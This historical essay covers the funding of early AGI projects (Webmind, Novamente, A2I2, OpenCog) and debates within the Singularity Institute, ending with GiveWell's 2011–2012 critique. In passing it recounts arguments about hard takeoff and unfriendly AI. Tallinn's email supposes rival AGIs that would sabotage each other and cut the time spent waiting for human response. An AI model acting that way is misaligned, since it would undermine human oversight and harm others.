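Hibbard's claim about cost has held up well. In 2003, $5 billion for one computer looked extravagant, and it was five times what Yudkowsky had tentatively budgeted for the institute's long-term stage. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the cost of that Indiana data centre at $39.3 billion as of October 2026. This is nearly eight times Hibbard's figure, or more than four times after inflation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates $35.8 billion for a site in Memphis in June,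 and the site has grown since. These figures are estimates, and they are not the price of a single AI, because a data centre may run many jobs for several users. Even so, a charity that relies on donations could not build one of these data centres.

Companies own most of the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft as the owners of the five largest by electrical power. But the owner of the computers does not always choose the AI's values, which Hibbard did not foresee. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, and it also uses Colossus 2. The company renting the computers trains the model and decides how it should behave, so control over the AI's values moves from whoever owns the computers to whoever can pay to use them.

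Hibbard was also mostly right about who would set an AI's values. OpenAI's "Model Spec" and Anthropic's "constitution" describe how each company wants its models to behave, and they are written by company staff, not legislatures. Researchers have more influence over these documents than Hibbard expected, but they write as employees, and the company can overrule them. This also weakens the case for Yudkowsky's faith in the brightest researchers, since the wealthiest organisations can hire them.

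His prediction about what companies would choose is harder to judge. Under the documents, a model should be honest and refuse some dangerous requests, even from paying customers, and there is no instruction to maximise profit. But a trustworthy model is also easier to sell, so we cannot tell from the wording alone whether a company would put profit or these values first if they conflicted. Writing a value down also does not ensure that training instils it, which was Yudkowsky's point about accidents.

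Events so far support Hibbard's view on speed. Competing companies have released successive AI products to the public over several years, and governments have had time to react. A hard takeoff could still happen, and it would leave a regulator much less time.

His threshold is out of date. Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle imply about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second for each chip equivalent to an Nvidia H100, a common AI processor. Hibbard did not say what precision he meant, but if low-precision operations count, a single chip would fall under his rule. A university laboratory with one such chip would need the same permission as a data centre with the equivalent of 818,000.

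The idea of finding projects through their computers has held up better. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI risk* cites a 2010 argument that AGI research, unlike nuclear weapons work, could be done in a garage. But Epoch AI now tracks 99 large data centres using satellite images, permits and company disclosures, so at least the biggest projects are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

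Hibbard overreached when he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He had shown that owners would have a motive to choose selfish values, but not that they nearly always would or that only a law could stop them. He also thought the public would have to force rules on the companies, whereas in 2026 some company heads were asking for legislation themselves.

A bigger problem with Hibbard's remedy is that his strict plan would have handed every powerful AI to a government, even though he expected governments to give their AIs political and military goals. He trusted an aggressive public movement to keep that government honest, but if the movement failed, no independent project would be left to compete with the government. Licensing avoids this by allowing several owners, but its inspectors would have to judge whether a design was safe, which even the developers of today's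 largest models cannot reliably do.

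## 2004 to 2010: AGI companies and the argument about investors

When Hibbard warned about wealthy organisations in 2003, the companies trying to build AGI were small and usually short of money. They included Novamente, led by Ben Goertzel, and Adaptive A.I. Inc. (A2I2), led by Peter Voss. Goertzel had lost an earlier company, Webmind, when it ran out of investors' money.

### Webmind

*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after Webmind closed, explains how the company began and failed. Webmind set out in early 1998 to create and sell the world's first truly intelligent computer program. The family of one co-founder, Lisa Pazer, put in enough money for about three months. In case the program took longer than that to build, the founders planned to use parts of it to predict financial markets from the news.

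A newspaper column about Webmind brought in money from wealthy readers, which lasted about half a year. A friend's loan then kept the company running until a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. More than once, cash reached the bank a couple of hours before payroll was due. Yet the Internet boom was so strong that the venture capitalists wanted to invest more than the founders would accept. Goertzel thought only a few of the early investors understood the project. A partner at the Chicago firm pitched it to others as a good story for cocktail parties, whether or not the machine ever worked.

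The market predictor did well in tests, but potential customers had seen too many frauds to believe in it. Webmind turned to sorting messages on financial message boards, then to classifying documents, and later to search and shopping recommendations. These products used parts of the AI engine, but the full engine was too slow for most of them. By early 2001 the engine had grown to 750,000 lines of code and was still hundreds of times too slow to be taught.

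Webmind at one point had 130 staff and very little revenue. An overseas media company agreed to invest in the summer of 2000, then withdrew after eight months of negotiation while technology shares were collapsing. A scandal involving another investor ended the replacement funding round, and Webmind closed at the start of April 2001.

Goertzel concluded that nobody could run creative research like a business, because researchers have to try many things that fail. He wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, as chip designers sometimes do. But he also wished he had hired better marketers, even if that had meant losing some of his scientists.

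Yudkowsky had warned in 2002 that a successful interim product would become a company's main business. Webmind's interim products, by contrast, took a lot of effort and never sold well enough to pay for the research.

### Novamente and A2I2

Goertzel next tried a charity and a company at the same time. In mid-2001, he and some former colleagues started the non-profit Real AI Institute, which held that no commercial organisation should own a real AI, though an AI might work for a company as a person does. It asked donors for $500,000 to support two scientists in the United States and twelve engineers and scientists in Brazil for a year. That June he also sought investors for Cognitive Bioscience (2001), a start-up with about a dozen former Webmind staff that would sell software for analysing gene and protein data. The company planned to establish itself in that niche before building a powerful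 AI.

Novamente relied on a similar mixture. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research - Help Wanted*, a December 2004 message to the SL4 list, Goertzel (2004) wrote that it had survived on a little research funding and on income from "narrow AI", software that does one kind of task. He added, "This is not the right way to build a thinking machine." He wanted a small team working full-time on AGI, and Novamente's non-profit side, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), was asking donors for $80,000 towards that work.

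Customers' needs also affected what Novamente built. In October 2010, Goertzel estimated on the blog where he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that he and his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of his AGI design. They had chosen that 40% largely for its usefulness in Novamente's commercial projects, rather than as the best base for AGI.

Voss started from a stronger financial position. According to TechEmergence's *AI in Business*, he had listed his first technology company on the Johannesburg stock exchange and sold it, which left him financially independent. He spent about ten years studying intelligence before returning to business. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Justin Corwin*, a profile of an A2I2 programmer, dates the company to December 2001 and says it aimed to develop and commercialise a general intelligence engine.

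Voss (2006) saw little evidence that AGI would harm people unless somebody designed it to. He argued that an AGI with a mind of its own might well be rational and moral, while one that was only a tool would be as good or bad as its user. He thought it mattered a great deal whether A2I2 or the military built the first AGI. He therefore shared Hibbard's concern about owners, but not Yudkowsky's concern that well-meaning owners might get it wrong.

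A2I2 finished its first engine in 2008 and went into business automating companies' telephone calls. Voss later said that this helped validate his approach but "totally shifted focus" away from general AI. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said in a statement carried by Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*. In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, he explained that writing human knowledge directly into a system always gets good results more quickly and cheaply than making the system more general, so a company that has to satisfy customers keeps choosing the narrow solution.

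Novamente and A2I2 are much better evidence for the interim-product argument than the personal experience Yudkowsky had offered. In both cases the pressure came from customers, so a charity that sold the same products would probably have faced it too. But the diversion at A2I2 was temporary. In early 2014, about six years after the first engine was finished, Voss formed a separate research company, AGI Innovations, and used the phone business to help fund it.

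### Corwin's case for a company

In December 2004, Justin Corwin, the A2I2 programmer, posted an essay to the SL4 list on how to estimate AI's economic value conservatively. He thought people who asked what AI was good for deserved an answer that an investor could use. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length in a reply on 29 December.

Corwin argued that even weak AI would create at least one complete industry. He admitted that a conservative estimate was nearly impossible, because it depended on three assumptions:

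- AI affects the economy before it transforms everything else.
- Its development is stable for long enough that people can put a value on its products.
- The developers keep control of what they build, and do not lose it to a government, to rivals who make the same breakthrough, or to thieves who copy the software.

He thought all three might hold for a while. He expected AI to advance through plateaus, beginning with the intelligence of a lower animal. In the most profitable period, businesses would use AI for decisions that were too general or expensive for ordinary software but did not need a person. AI would handle more of these decisions as it became cheaper and more capable. Eventually, another kind of intelligence would overturn any economic plan, but he had no real evidence about how many profitable years would come first.

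Corwin's fundraising essay was unusually frank. He would not make up a product worth a fortune, because he thought that would be dishonest, and he said he could not defend AI research to someone who mainly wanted a venture capital return. At best, he could compare AI to technologies such as electrical power, which did not fit the world they arrived in and created industries of their own.

He was very doubtful that either charity, the Singularity Institute or AGIRI, was better suited to the work. He did not believe a few people without money could solve AI, or that anyone could solve it quickly. He thought it would need a great deal of research and data, and that people needed reasons to join and fund the effort.

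The following September, another list member suggested that the first AGI might come from "one mad genius", and Corwin (2005) gave Google as a counterexample. Its two founders had the original idea, but other people designed the file system and the computing clusters that determined what the company could do. Corwin added that a person working alone makes conceptual mistakes and gets stuck on a theory. He thought several people would have to do serious work on an AI's core, though the project didn't need to be as large as a Microsoft business unit.

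That last argument is about safety as well as speed, though Corwin did not present it that way. In 2002 the Institute had struggled to replace a single $24,000 fellowship. A charity that short of money can't hire a second expert to look for errors in the first one's design, and Yudkowsky feared an unnoticed error. If AGI does need a large team and careful people refuse investors' money, less careful people may also build it instead.

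The cost of today's data centres suggests that Corwin was right about scale. He underestimated the size of the organisation, if anything.

### The questions that investors ask

Yudkowsky objected mainly to fundraising's effect on the fundraiser. He wrote that people's answers change with the questions others ask them, and that someone who keeps arguing about the wrong question comes to treat it as the important one. He gave an example from his youth, when relatives repeatedly told him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He argued against them so often that he later made the opposite mistake of believing that any superintelligent AI would inevitably be benevolent.

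He cared about whether somebody would build a Friendly AI before somebody else built a self-improving AI that wasn't Friendly, which he thought was easier. He expected venture capitalists to ask whether AI could make money, not about this. In his view, a founder who spent months developing clever answers for them would end up persuading himself too. By the time anybody raised the subject of safety, the plan would be fixed and the founder could only rationalise it.

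Yudkowsky also argued that a founder who wants to sound reasonable to investors may repeat the same doubt at every step of the argument. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI transforms the world, and that if it does, each of three further consequences is independently 90% likely. The chance that all of this happens is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 44%. Someone who applies the 60% again at each consequence gets (0.6 × 0.9)³, or about 16%, and may decide that the outcome is too unlikely to plan for. Yudkowsky wanted people to count the doubt once, when deciding how much weight the plan deserved, and then to plan as if the transformation were certain.

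His second objection was that the profitable years might never come. In 2002 he had opposed starting a company partly because time might be short. Now he argued that a company's success could itself set off the disaster. If AI improved only as fast as people built better computers, there could be "a nice little decade" in which it made money. But if AI became able to improve itself, that decade would never happen. An AI just short of that ability might earn a billion dollars, and the directors might spend the money on a supercomputer that let it improve itself.

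Corwin's forecast has been the better one so far, because there has been no hard takeoff. Yudkowsky was closer on what the directors would do, since AI companies use the success of one model to raise money for computers to train a more capable one.

His argument about investors' questions is harder to test. The evidence he had was that Corwin had written an essay on AI's economic potential without mentioning self-improvement, and had said that safety concerns were not helpful "in this kind of planning" and informed his interest in AI only secondarily. This fits the theory, but Corwin may have left safety out because he was writing about revenue. Voss had enough money not to depend on investors for a living, and he still thought AGI would probably be safe unless someone designed it to be harmful. People who already believe that have less reason to avoid investors, so the belief may lead them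 to take investment rather than result from it.

Even so, the mechanism is plausible, and a founder can take a simple precaution against it. Yudkowsky told Corwin to keep any thinking about how to persuade venture capitalists entirely separate from planning for the Singularity. This is difficult for one person, but easier if somebody who doesn't raise money has the authority to stop the project.

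### Donors have questions too

Charities also have to persuade people to fund them, and Yudkowsky partly conceded this in the same message. Corwin had defended A2I2 by comparing it with the non-profits, and Yudkowsky objected that a plan has to work whatever anyone else is doing. "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing," he wrote; a project has to be adequate, which is much harder. He said he had learned this the hard way, and called the comparison a fallacy that comes from arguing with people, since anyone who wants funding will argue that theirs is the best effort. Charities make that argument to donors as often as companies make it to investors.

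Goertzel had been just as optimistic with donors as with investors. In its appeal, the Real AI Institute told donors that, by all appearances, no other group in the world was pushing hard towards a complete digital mind. It expected to launch a "baby" one by the end of March 2002 and said that only a lack of money could stop it. In December 2004, Goertzel still described Novamente's stage of development as preliminary.

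The two kinds of fundraising probably distort beliefs in different directions, though. Investors reward a founder for believing that the product will sell and the danger is remote, while donors to a safety charity reward its staff for believing that the danger is great and that they are the right people to deal with it. If the staff are wrong, the charity wastes money, but if the founder is wrong, the company may release something dangerous, so Yudkowsky had some reason to worry more about investors.

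But a charity can stay wrong for longer than a company. Webmind learned from its poor sales that few people wanted its products. Donors who fund a theory of safe AI may not learn for many years whether it works, and until then they have to judge it largely by the arguments of the people asking for money.

### Why venture funds suited AGI badly

Most venture capitalists did not want to fund AGI projects. In November 2007, members of the AGI mailing list discussed why, and agreed that venture capitalists usually want to know that a technology is feasible before funding it. One researcher argued that no AGI project could meet that standard because some uncertainty would remain until the system was finished, so investors who insisted on certainty would never get AGI.

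Another member replied that this was not the investors' problem. A venture fund manages other people's money, and those people can sue if it does not investigate its investments properly. Angel investors, rich individuals who invest their own money, can accept terrible odds. He therefore thought an AGI company would do better with angels unless its technology was already exceptionally complete.

Suppose a project needs $25 million and has a 1% chance of becoming worth $10 billion. Its expected value is $100 million, four times its cost. A billionaire who finds the idea exciting can take that bet without having to justify a loss to anyone. A fund manager who takes it has a 99% chance of having to explain to clients why their money went to a project that nobody could show was feasible.

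The same member warned founders that an investor who funds a project on a whim usually gets the power to interfere with it on a whim. He suggested that anyone with the skill to build AGI could first solve some other valuable problem in computer science, sell the result, and use the money and reputation to build AGI without investors. Yudkowsky had rejected this sell-first strategy in 2002 for lack of time. Voss had already tried it, but his company A2I2 then needed customers of its own.

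### OpenCog

In 2008, the Singularity Institute and Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. The Institute's money paid a couple of programmers to extract code from Novamente's private software and turn it into a version anyone could use. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, though in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* he said he never directed any of its research apart from OpenCog. There was occasional talk of working together more closely, but this never happened.

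The arrangement was odd, because Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, had written in January 2005 that if Goertzel's project, Novamente, ever succeeded, "we all die". When someone later asked how the two men had resolved their argument, Yudkowsky answered that each was convinced the other was "mostly harmless". That makes sense if he expected Goertzel's design to fail, but it would be a poor reason for the Institute to help pay for it.

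Fundraising may be part of the explanation. Someone at the Institute later complained that sceptics had refused to support an organisation that did not write code and had objected to Yudkowsky's lack of academic credentials. The Institute could answer the first objection with OpenCog and the second with Professor Goertzel, but neither made much difference. If those objections influenced the decision, potential donors had drawn a safety charity towards AGI development by judging it on the wrong criteria, much as Yudkowsky had said investors would.

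By Goertzel's account, the relationship weakened when Michael Vassar took over from Tyler Emerson as the Institute's leader. The Institute decided OpenCog no longer fit its focus. Goertzel eventually gave up the title, since he was no longer directing research there, and stayed on as an adviser. He described all this as ordinary for a small organisation and spoke warmly of the Institute. OpenCog slowed down in 2009, partly because the Institute had stopped funding it and partly because Novamente had won fewer contracts that could use it.

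OpenCog lost support from the charity and the company that backed it at about the same time. The charity had changed its leaders and priorities, and the company had to work on what its customers wanted.

### Goertzel's case for building first

Goertzel's quarrel with the Institute became public in October 2010, after its supporters filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. He replied by attacking what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea": that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it in print, so he put one together from conversations and online writing:

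1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that started with roughly human values could quickly lose them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

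He found the first premise reasonably plausible, but had pointed out to his critics that nobody was planning to choose a mind at random. Developers would be making one out of human ideas and intending it to be good for people. He rejected the second because human values had changed a great deal over history and had turned out to be robust. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected it to reach that level somewhat gradually. On the fourth, he believed nobody could estimate the odds without experimenting on early systems.

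He also doubted that anyone could prove a useful AGI safe. A proof would need a precise mathematical definition of safety, which nobody had, and would depend on a theory of physics that might later change.

His alternative was to build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics along with their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technology. He worried more about malicious people misusing early systems than about a hard takeoff, and he thought delay would do harm, because AGI could cure diseases that were killing people every day.

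Each side's position in this disagreement largely determines what it should think about commercial funding. If Goertzel was right, a company that sold robot butlers would be paying for safety research and building the systems that researchers needed to study. The Institute's position implied that every sale would bring the danger closer, and that a charity building the same robots would be no safer.

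Experience has supported Goertzel's method, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on models that companies have built. It has not shown that what researchers learn from weak systems will hold for much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky doubted when he objected to Hibbard's happiness law. Goertzel's plan also relied on humanity being able to pause once it had learned enough from the early systems, but by then the companies selling them would have customers, investors and a strong reason to continue.

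### What Goertzel thought it would cost

That same month, Goertzel described the smallest team he thought could make fast progress. It would have ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers, five people for robotics, five for virtual worlds, and five for systems administration, testing, project management and documentation. Goertzel, his colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager would bring the total to 33. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, or about $5 million with an office and computers. He wanted five years of funding, a total of $25 million.

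The sum was far larger than anything he had asked donors for before.

| Date | Who was to pay | Sum | What he or his colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2001 | Donors to the Real AI Institute | $500,000 | A "baby" digital mind by March 2002 |
| December 2004 | Donors to AGIRI | $80,000 | Novamente controlling a character in a simulated world by the end of 2005 |
| October 2010 | A wealthy individual or institution | $10 million to $35 million, depending on location | An "AGI toddler", probably within five years |

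Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford to fund his project. Many respected it but were not confident enough in its success to pay for it. He expected that if they asked an AI expert at a local university, the expert would tell them human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that, unless he got lucky, he would need an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration so impressive that funders had to take AGI seriously. He would have to build it without the money he was trying to raise.

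This would have been true whether the money came as a gift or an investment. Goertzel called AGI ethics a very important problem, but he did not expect progress on ethics to persuade anyone to pay. He expected to persuade funders by showing what the system could do.

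## 2011 and 2012: donors ask whether a safety institute should sell products

Goertzel decided in October 2010 that nobody would fund his AGI project until he had something impressive to show. In February 2011, the Singularity Institute heard much the same from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which advises donors on which charities do the most good with their money. Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's visiting fellows programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. He wrote up the conversation, and Murray and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, added corrections.

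Karnofsky had already expressed doubts in GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), where he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. He explained in the comments that he preferred projects with some tangible result in the short or medium term. He thought they were more accountable and more likely to succeed, because there were more chances to discover errors in the beliefs behind them.

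### One very large donor

The Institute told Karnofsky that it spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned around $80,000, and the president, Michael Vassar, earned $60,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Over the past year the Institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the venture capitalist Peter Thiel.

Thiel's gift was between 36% and 50% of the Institute's income. Without it, the Institute would have had $250,000 to $450,000 to cover $500,000 of costs. As a donor, Thiel had no vote on the board, but if he had stopped giving, the Institute would have had to find the money elsewhere or cut its spending by between a tenth and a half.

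Brandon Reinhart examined the Institute's tax filings while deciding whether to donate. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), he reported that its assets could not cover a year of spending. He had expected a broad base of small donors, but a few people provided most of the money. Three of them, including Thiel, gave $323,000 in 2007. Reinhart advised the Institute to save more and decided to donate anyway.

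Thiel may not even have agreed with the Institute. After watching him speak at its conferences, Karnofsky got the impression that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which fits badly with the belief that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought Thiel might be giving because he liked the conference or wanted to encourage ambitious technology. If this guess was right, the largest donor had little reason to check whether the safety research was any good.

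The Institute had no immediate plans for extra money, although it thought a project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky concluded that it was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He still wanted to know whether existing donors should keep supporting it (a "hold", in stock analysts' terms) or stop (a "sell").

### Karnofsky's test

Karnofsky agreed with the Institute that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival and that building a Friendly one first would be enormously valuable, but he doubted that this team could do it. He knew little about AI research, and the people he expected to know more mostly ignored the Institute's arguments or disagreed with them. He therefore needed a way to judge the team as an outsider.

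He reasoned that the Institute's value depended on whether its staff had rare insight and ability. People who have those can usually turn them into something others recognise, such as a patent, a publication or a commercial product. The Institute had few such achievements, and its publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned.

He thought that if the staff had unique insights into AGI, they should be able to develop harmless products along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software, though he did not claim that making AI safe required a product. These products would bring in money, prestige and useful contacts. They would also make the staff answerable to something other than their own intuitions, which he considered quite valuable in itself.

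The Institute replied that it was trying to publish more in academic journals. It had little to show partly because it had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky gave up on Flare, his programming language. Karnofsky did not object to people changing their minds, but said that as an outsider he would wait for the achievements. Flare illustrates his concern, because it never had customers who could show whether it was useful.

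### Products that give away too much

The Institute was less sure about patents and products. It wanted someone to build Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and it feared that releasing knowledge useful for AGI in general would help the wrong people. Karnofsky doubted that this risk outweighed the benefits for a product like translation software. The Institute disagreed, but said it was still discussing the question internally and might change its mind.

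This objection differed from the one Yudkowsky made in 2002. He had feared that a successful product would take over the team's time, which a charity could avoid by handing the product to other people. Handing it over does not help if competitors can learn how to build AGI from the product.

The objection is most serious for the products that would have impressed Karnofsky. A program that could only have come from a rare insight into AGI would be excellent evidence of the team's ability, but it would also give rivals strong reason to study it. A translation program built with ordinary methods would reveal no secrets, but it would not show that the team had any such insight.

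A company can sell a program without explaining how it works, so a product can reveal less than a published paper. But employees who leave can take what they know with them, and rivals at least learn that such a program is possible. A method developed for a harmless use can also have harmful ones. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. The Institute's concern was therefore more reasonable than it may have looked in 2011, at least for methods that a team publishes.

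Its own record was inconsistent, though, because it had helped to pay for OpenCog, whose code anyone could use.

Secrecy also makes a charity hard to judge, because donors can't tell a team that is hiding dangerous discoveries from one that has made none. One commenter on *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, gave the Institute's secrecy as a reason for never having donated more than £10. The commenter found the secrecy understandable but said it left people with "absolutely no idea" what a donation achieved.

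### The call with Tallinn and Amodei

The Institute had named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of its two most impressive supporters, and Karnofsky thought that talking to Tallinn might change his own mind. They spoke on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei also took part; he later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, in which Tallinn invested. Karnofsky and Tallinn edited a paraphrased transcript, which Karnofsky published with their later emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

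Karnofsky described his market test and asked whether it was fair. Tallinn answered that he cared about the final result, not commercial by-products. He put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared the Institute's work to searching for a cure for a terminal disease, and said that asking it for saleable products was like demanding that the cure also be useful for something else.

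The comparison answers only part of Karnofsky's question, because a dying patient choosing which researchers to fund needs some sign that they are competent, even if he doesn't care what else a cure can do. Tallinn, who had programmed computers for most of his life, offered his own judgment that the Institute's staff were very intelligent and deeply familiar with the problems. A technically skilled person who has talked to a team at length may well learn more about it than a customer would, without any dangerous method becoming public. But Tallinn was already a donor, so Karnofsky could not treat him as a neutral judge.

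Tallinn wanted many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and knew of only two to five. He called saleable products an obvious tactic for a commercial AGI start-up, and said the world needed a variety of research teams and tactics. He did not discuss whether investors might make a safety-conscious group less careful.

In an email to Karnofsky on 25 May, he considered the effects of competition. If several groups had rival AGIs, he thought, each would be under enormous pressure to make its system the most powerful, to reduce the time the system spent waiting for a person to respond, and to sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it mattered little, because the first reckless owner to switch on such a system would probably win anyway.

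Tallinn did not connect this point with his wish for more groups. A new group adds ideas, but if it builds AGI it also adds a competitor, even if its founders are careful. His argument for variety is therefore much better as advice on funding safety research than on how many AGI companies there should be.

Amodei spoke twice but did not discuss products or the choice between a charity and a company. He first suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might have insights in the next few years that changed how people thought about intelligent systems. With so much AI research going on, he wondered whether the Institute's work would turn out to be relevant. Tallinn thought such surprises were more likely to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups, with Google a possible exception. He said the Institute's work was still worth doing given the stakes, and compared it to defusing a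 bomb.

Amodei replied that he understood the wish to be cautious, but that this framing of the problem might be completely wrong. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they most likely would not apply to what happened. He said there might be no bomb, or one very different from what people expected, and that trying to defuse it might set it off.

Those doubts concern the Institute's theory and would apply equally if investors had funded it. They are not evidence that Amodei already preferred companies in 2011. They still matter for funding, because if large companies' work was going to change what the safety problem looked like, researchers without access to that work might study the wrong problem.

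In the emails, Karnofsky took a similar doubt further, arguing that anyone developing knowledge for the distant future was probably wasting their time because people could by then use better tools to produce the same knowledge much faster. This is a reason for donors to wait. Tallinn answered that he gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and that people should not just wait for something irreversible to happen.

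### The public critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He argued in much of the essay that its approach to Friendly AI was itself dangerous. He also broadened his earlier complaint about accountability. He thought non-profits often fail because they lack the feedback that leads to success in other fields, so a good one has to create its own. The Institute had recently published a strategic plan, but he found its goals either very basic, such as a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. He again suggested that the Institute produce harmless innovations, particularly ones that would sell, and obtain more impressive endorsements.

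He advised donors to withhold their money from the Institute. Those who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction could pay into a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which they could recommend grants later. He expected this either to give the Institute a reason to improve or to leave the money available for a better recipient. Amodei was one of nine people he thanked for comments on a draft, though he noted that they did not necessarily agree with it.

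Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, had also read the draft and conceded that many of the criticisms were correct, especially those about past competence. He answered the rest in July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He wrote that the staff had often thought about products they could sell, but that most would be "large distractions" from their main work. This was essentially the reason Yudkowsky had given in 2002, and Muehlhauser did not repeat the argument about dangerous knowledge.

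He made an exception for the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation that would teach people to reason better. Because teaching was its mission, it could sell its teaching without being distracted. A safety charity could apply the same rule to any proposed product by asking whether customers would be paying for work it already wanted to do.

Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute should test itself wherever it could, but pointed out that nobody can get quick feedback on a thirty-year forecast. He admitted that the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group with similar concerns, had more outside recognition, including many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards. The comparison is a good answer to the view that only a market can provide an outside test, but a weak defence of his own organisation.

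He also thought the Institute would be easier to reform than to replace, because it already had donors, public attention and experience. He wrote that if a more effective and equally flexible organisation appeared, the Institute should probably close and try to send its donors there.

### What a sale would reveal

The Institute already had one product, the Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology that it had run since 2006 and charged for since 2008. Reinhart found that the conference made a surplus in 2010. The surplus showed that the staff could organise an event people would pay for, but it was very little evidence of whether they could make AI safe.

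Translation software would have been a better test, because it would have shown whether the team could turn its ideas into a working program, finish it, and fix it when users complained. Customers with no interest in the team's mission would also have been useful judges, since they would have cared only about how well the program worked.

Sales cannot show whether a team would notice a danger that has not yet appeared, or whether it would hold back a profitable system that might be unsafe. Voss, who had built and sold a technology company before A2I2, thought AGI would probably be safe unless somebody designed it to be harmful. Yudkowsky, who had no such success, thought the opposite, and their business records don't help determine who was right.

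A rough calculation shows how much a donor could learn from a product. Suppose the donor thinks a team has a 10% chance of having rare insight into AI safety. Teams without it produce a successful product 5% of the time, the ordinary success rate Yudkowsky quoted in 2002. If insight into safety also makes people much better at building products, a team with that insight might succeed 50% of the time, his upper limit for a very good idea. If it hardly helps, the team might succeed 10% of the time.

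After a success, the donor's new estimate is the share of all successes that come from insightful teams. In the first case this is (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53%.

| How much insight into safety helps a team sell products | Donor's estimate before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot (50% succeed) | 10% | 53% | 5.5% |
| A little (10% succeed) | 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

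A successful product would be strong evidence only if the two abilities are closely related. A failure would be weak evidence either way, because most products fail. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about a similar link, between success and good reasoning in general. Muehlhauser cited psychological research in which rationality only weakly predicted success in life. Karnofsky replied that he thought it was a strong predictor among people as well educated and comfortable as the Institute's supporters.

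Knowledge of how AI systems work probably helps with both safety and products, so the truth may lie between the two rows. A commercial success therefore has some value to a donor, but that is a poor reason to start a business. A2I2's telephone business was similar to the speech recognition that Karnofsky suggested, and it had almost stopped the company's AGI research. Karnofsky listed the benefits of a product without discussing this drawback.

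A commenter on Muehlhauser's reply suggested that the Institute's staff take a cheaper route and try their reasoning on the stock market, first with imaginary money and then with $1,000, investing more if it kept growing. Nobody would learn anything about AGI from their trades, and the trial would take only staff time. But a few months of profits could easily be luck, and wouldn't show whether the staff understood AI.

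### Checks on a charity without customers

Donors can hold a charity to account, but some of the Institute's donors had a reason not to look closely at its work. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the Institute's supporters he met relied mainly on the argument that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. Anyone who believes this will keep giving however badly the staff perform, because poor results only reduce a chance that was already tiny. Although the Institute could not control why people gave, its representatives rejected the argument in 2011, and Muehlhauser did so again in 2012, saying that the probability of a large impact was not tiny.

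Donors can also discourage a charity from being honest. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803 from the Institute, 22% of its budget for the year. Karnofsky saw this as a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and was unhappy that the Institute had explained so little in public. By July 2012 the Institute had won court judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars, and at least three staff members were regularly checking the accounts. Muehlhauser expected donors to punish the Institute for reporting the theft, and said he knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody.

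A reader asked why the Institute had no outside audit. California requires one only when a charity's donations reach $2 million a year, and the Institute was well below that. Muehlhauser said the Institute was hiring a bookkeeper to prepare its accounts for an audit, and he offered to set aside donations to pay for it. An audit would help find missing money but would not assess the quality of the research.

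More small donors would have made the Institute less dependent on Thiel. A volunteer with experience of the charities behind Wikipedia recommended this in the comments on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, partly because it limits the influence of large donors. But small donors probably watch a charity less closely. Somebody who gives $50 has little reason to spend a week reading tax filings, as Reinhart did, while somebody who gives $250,000 can afford to hire an expert.

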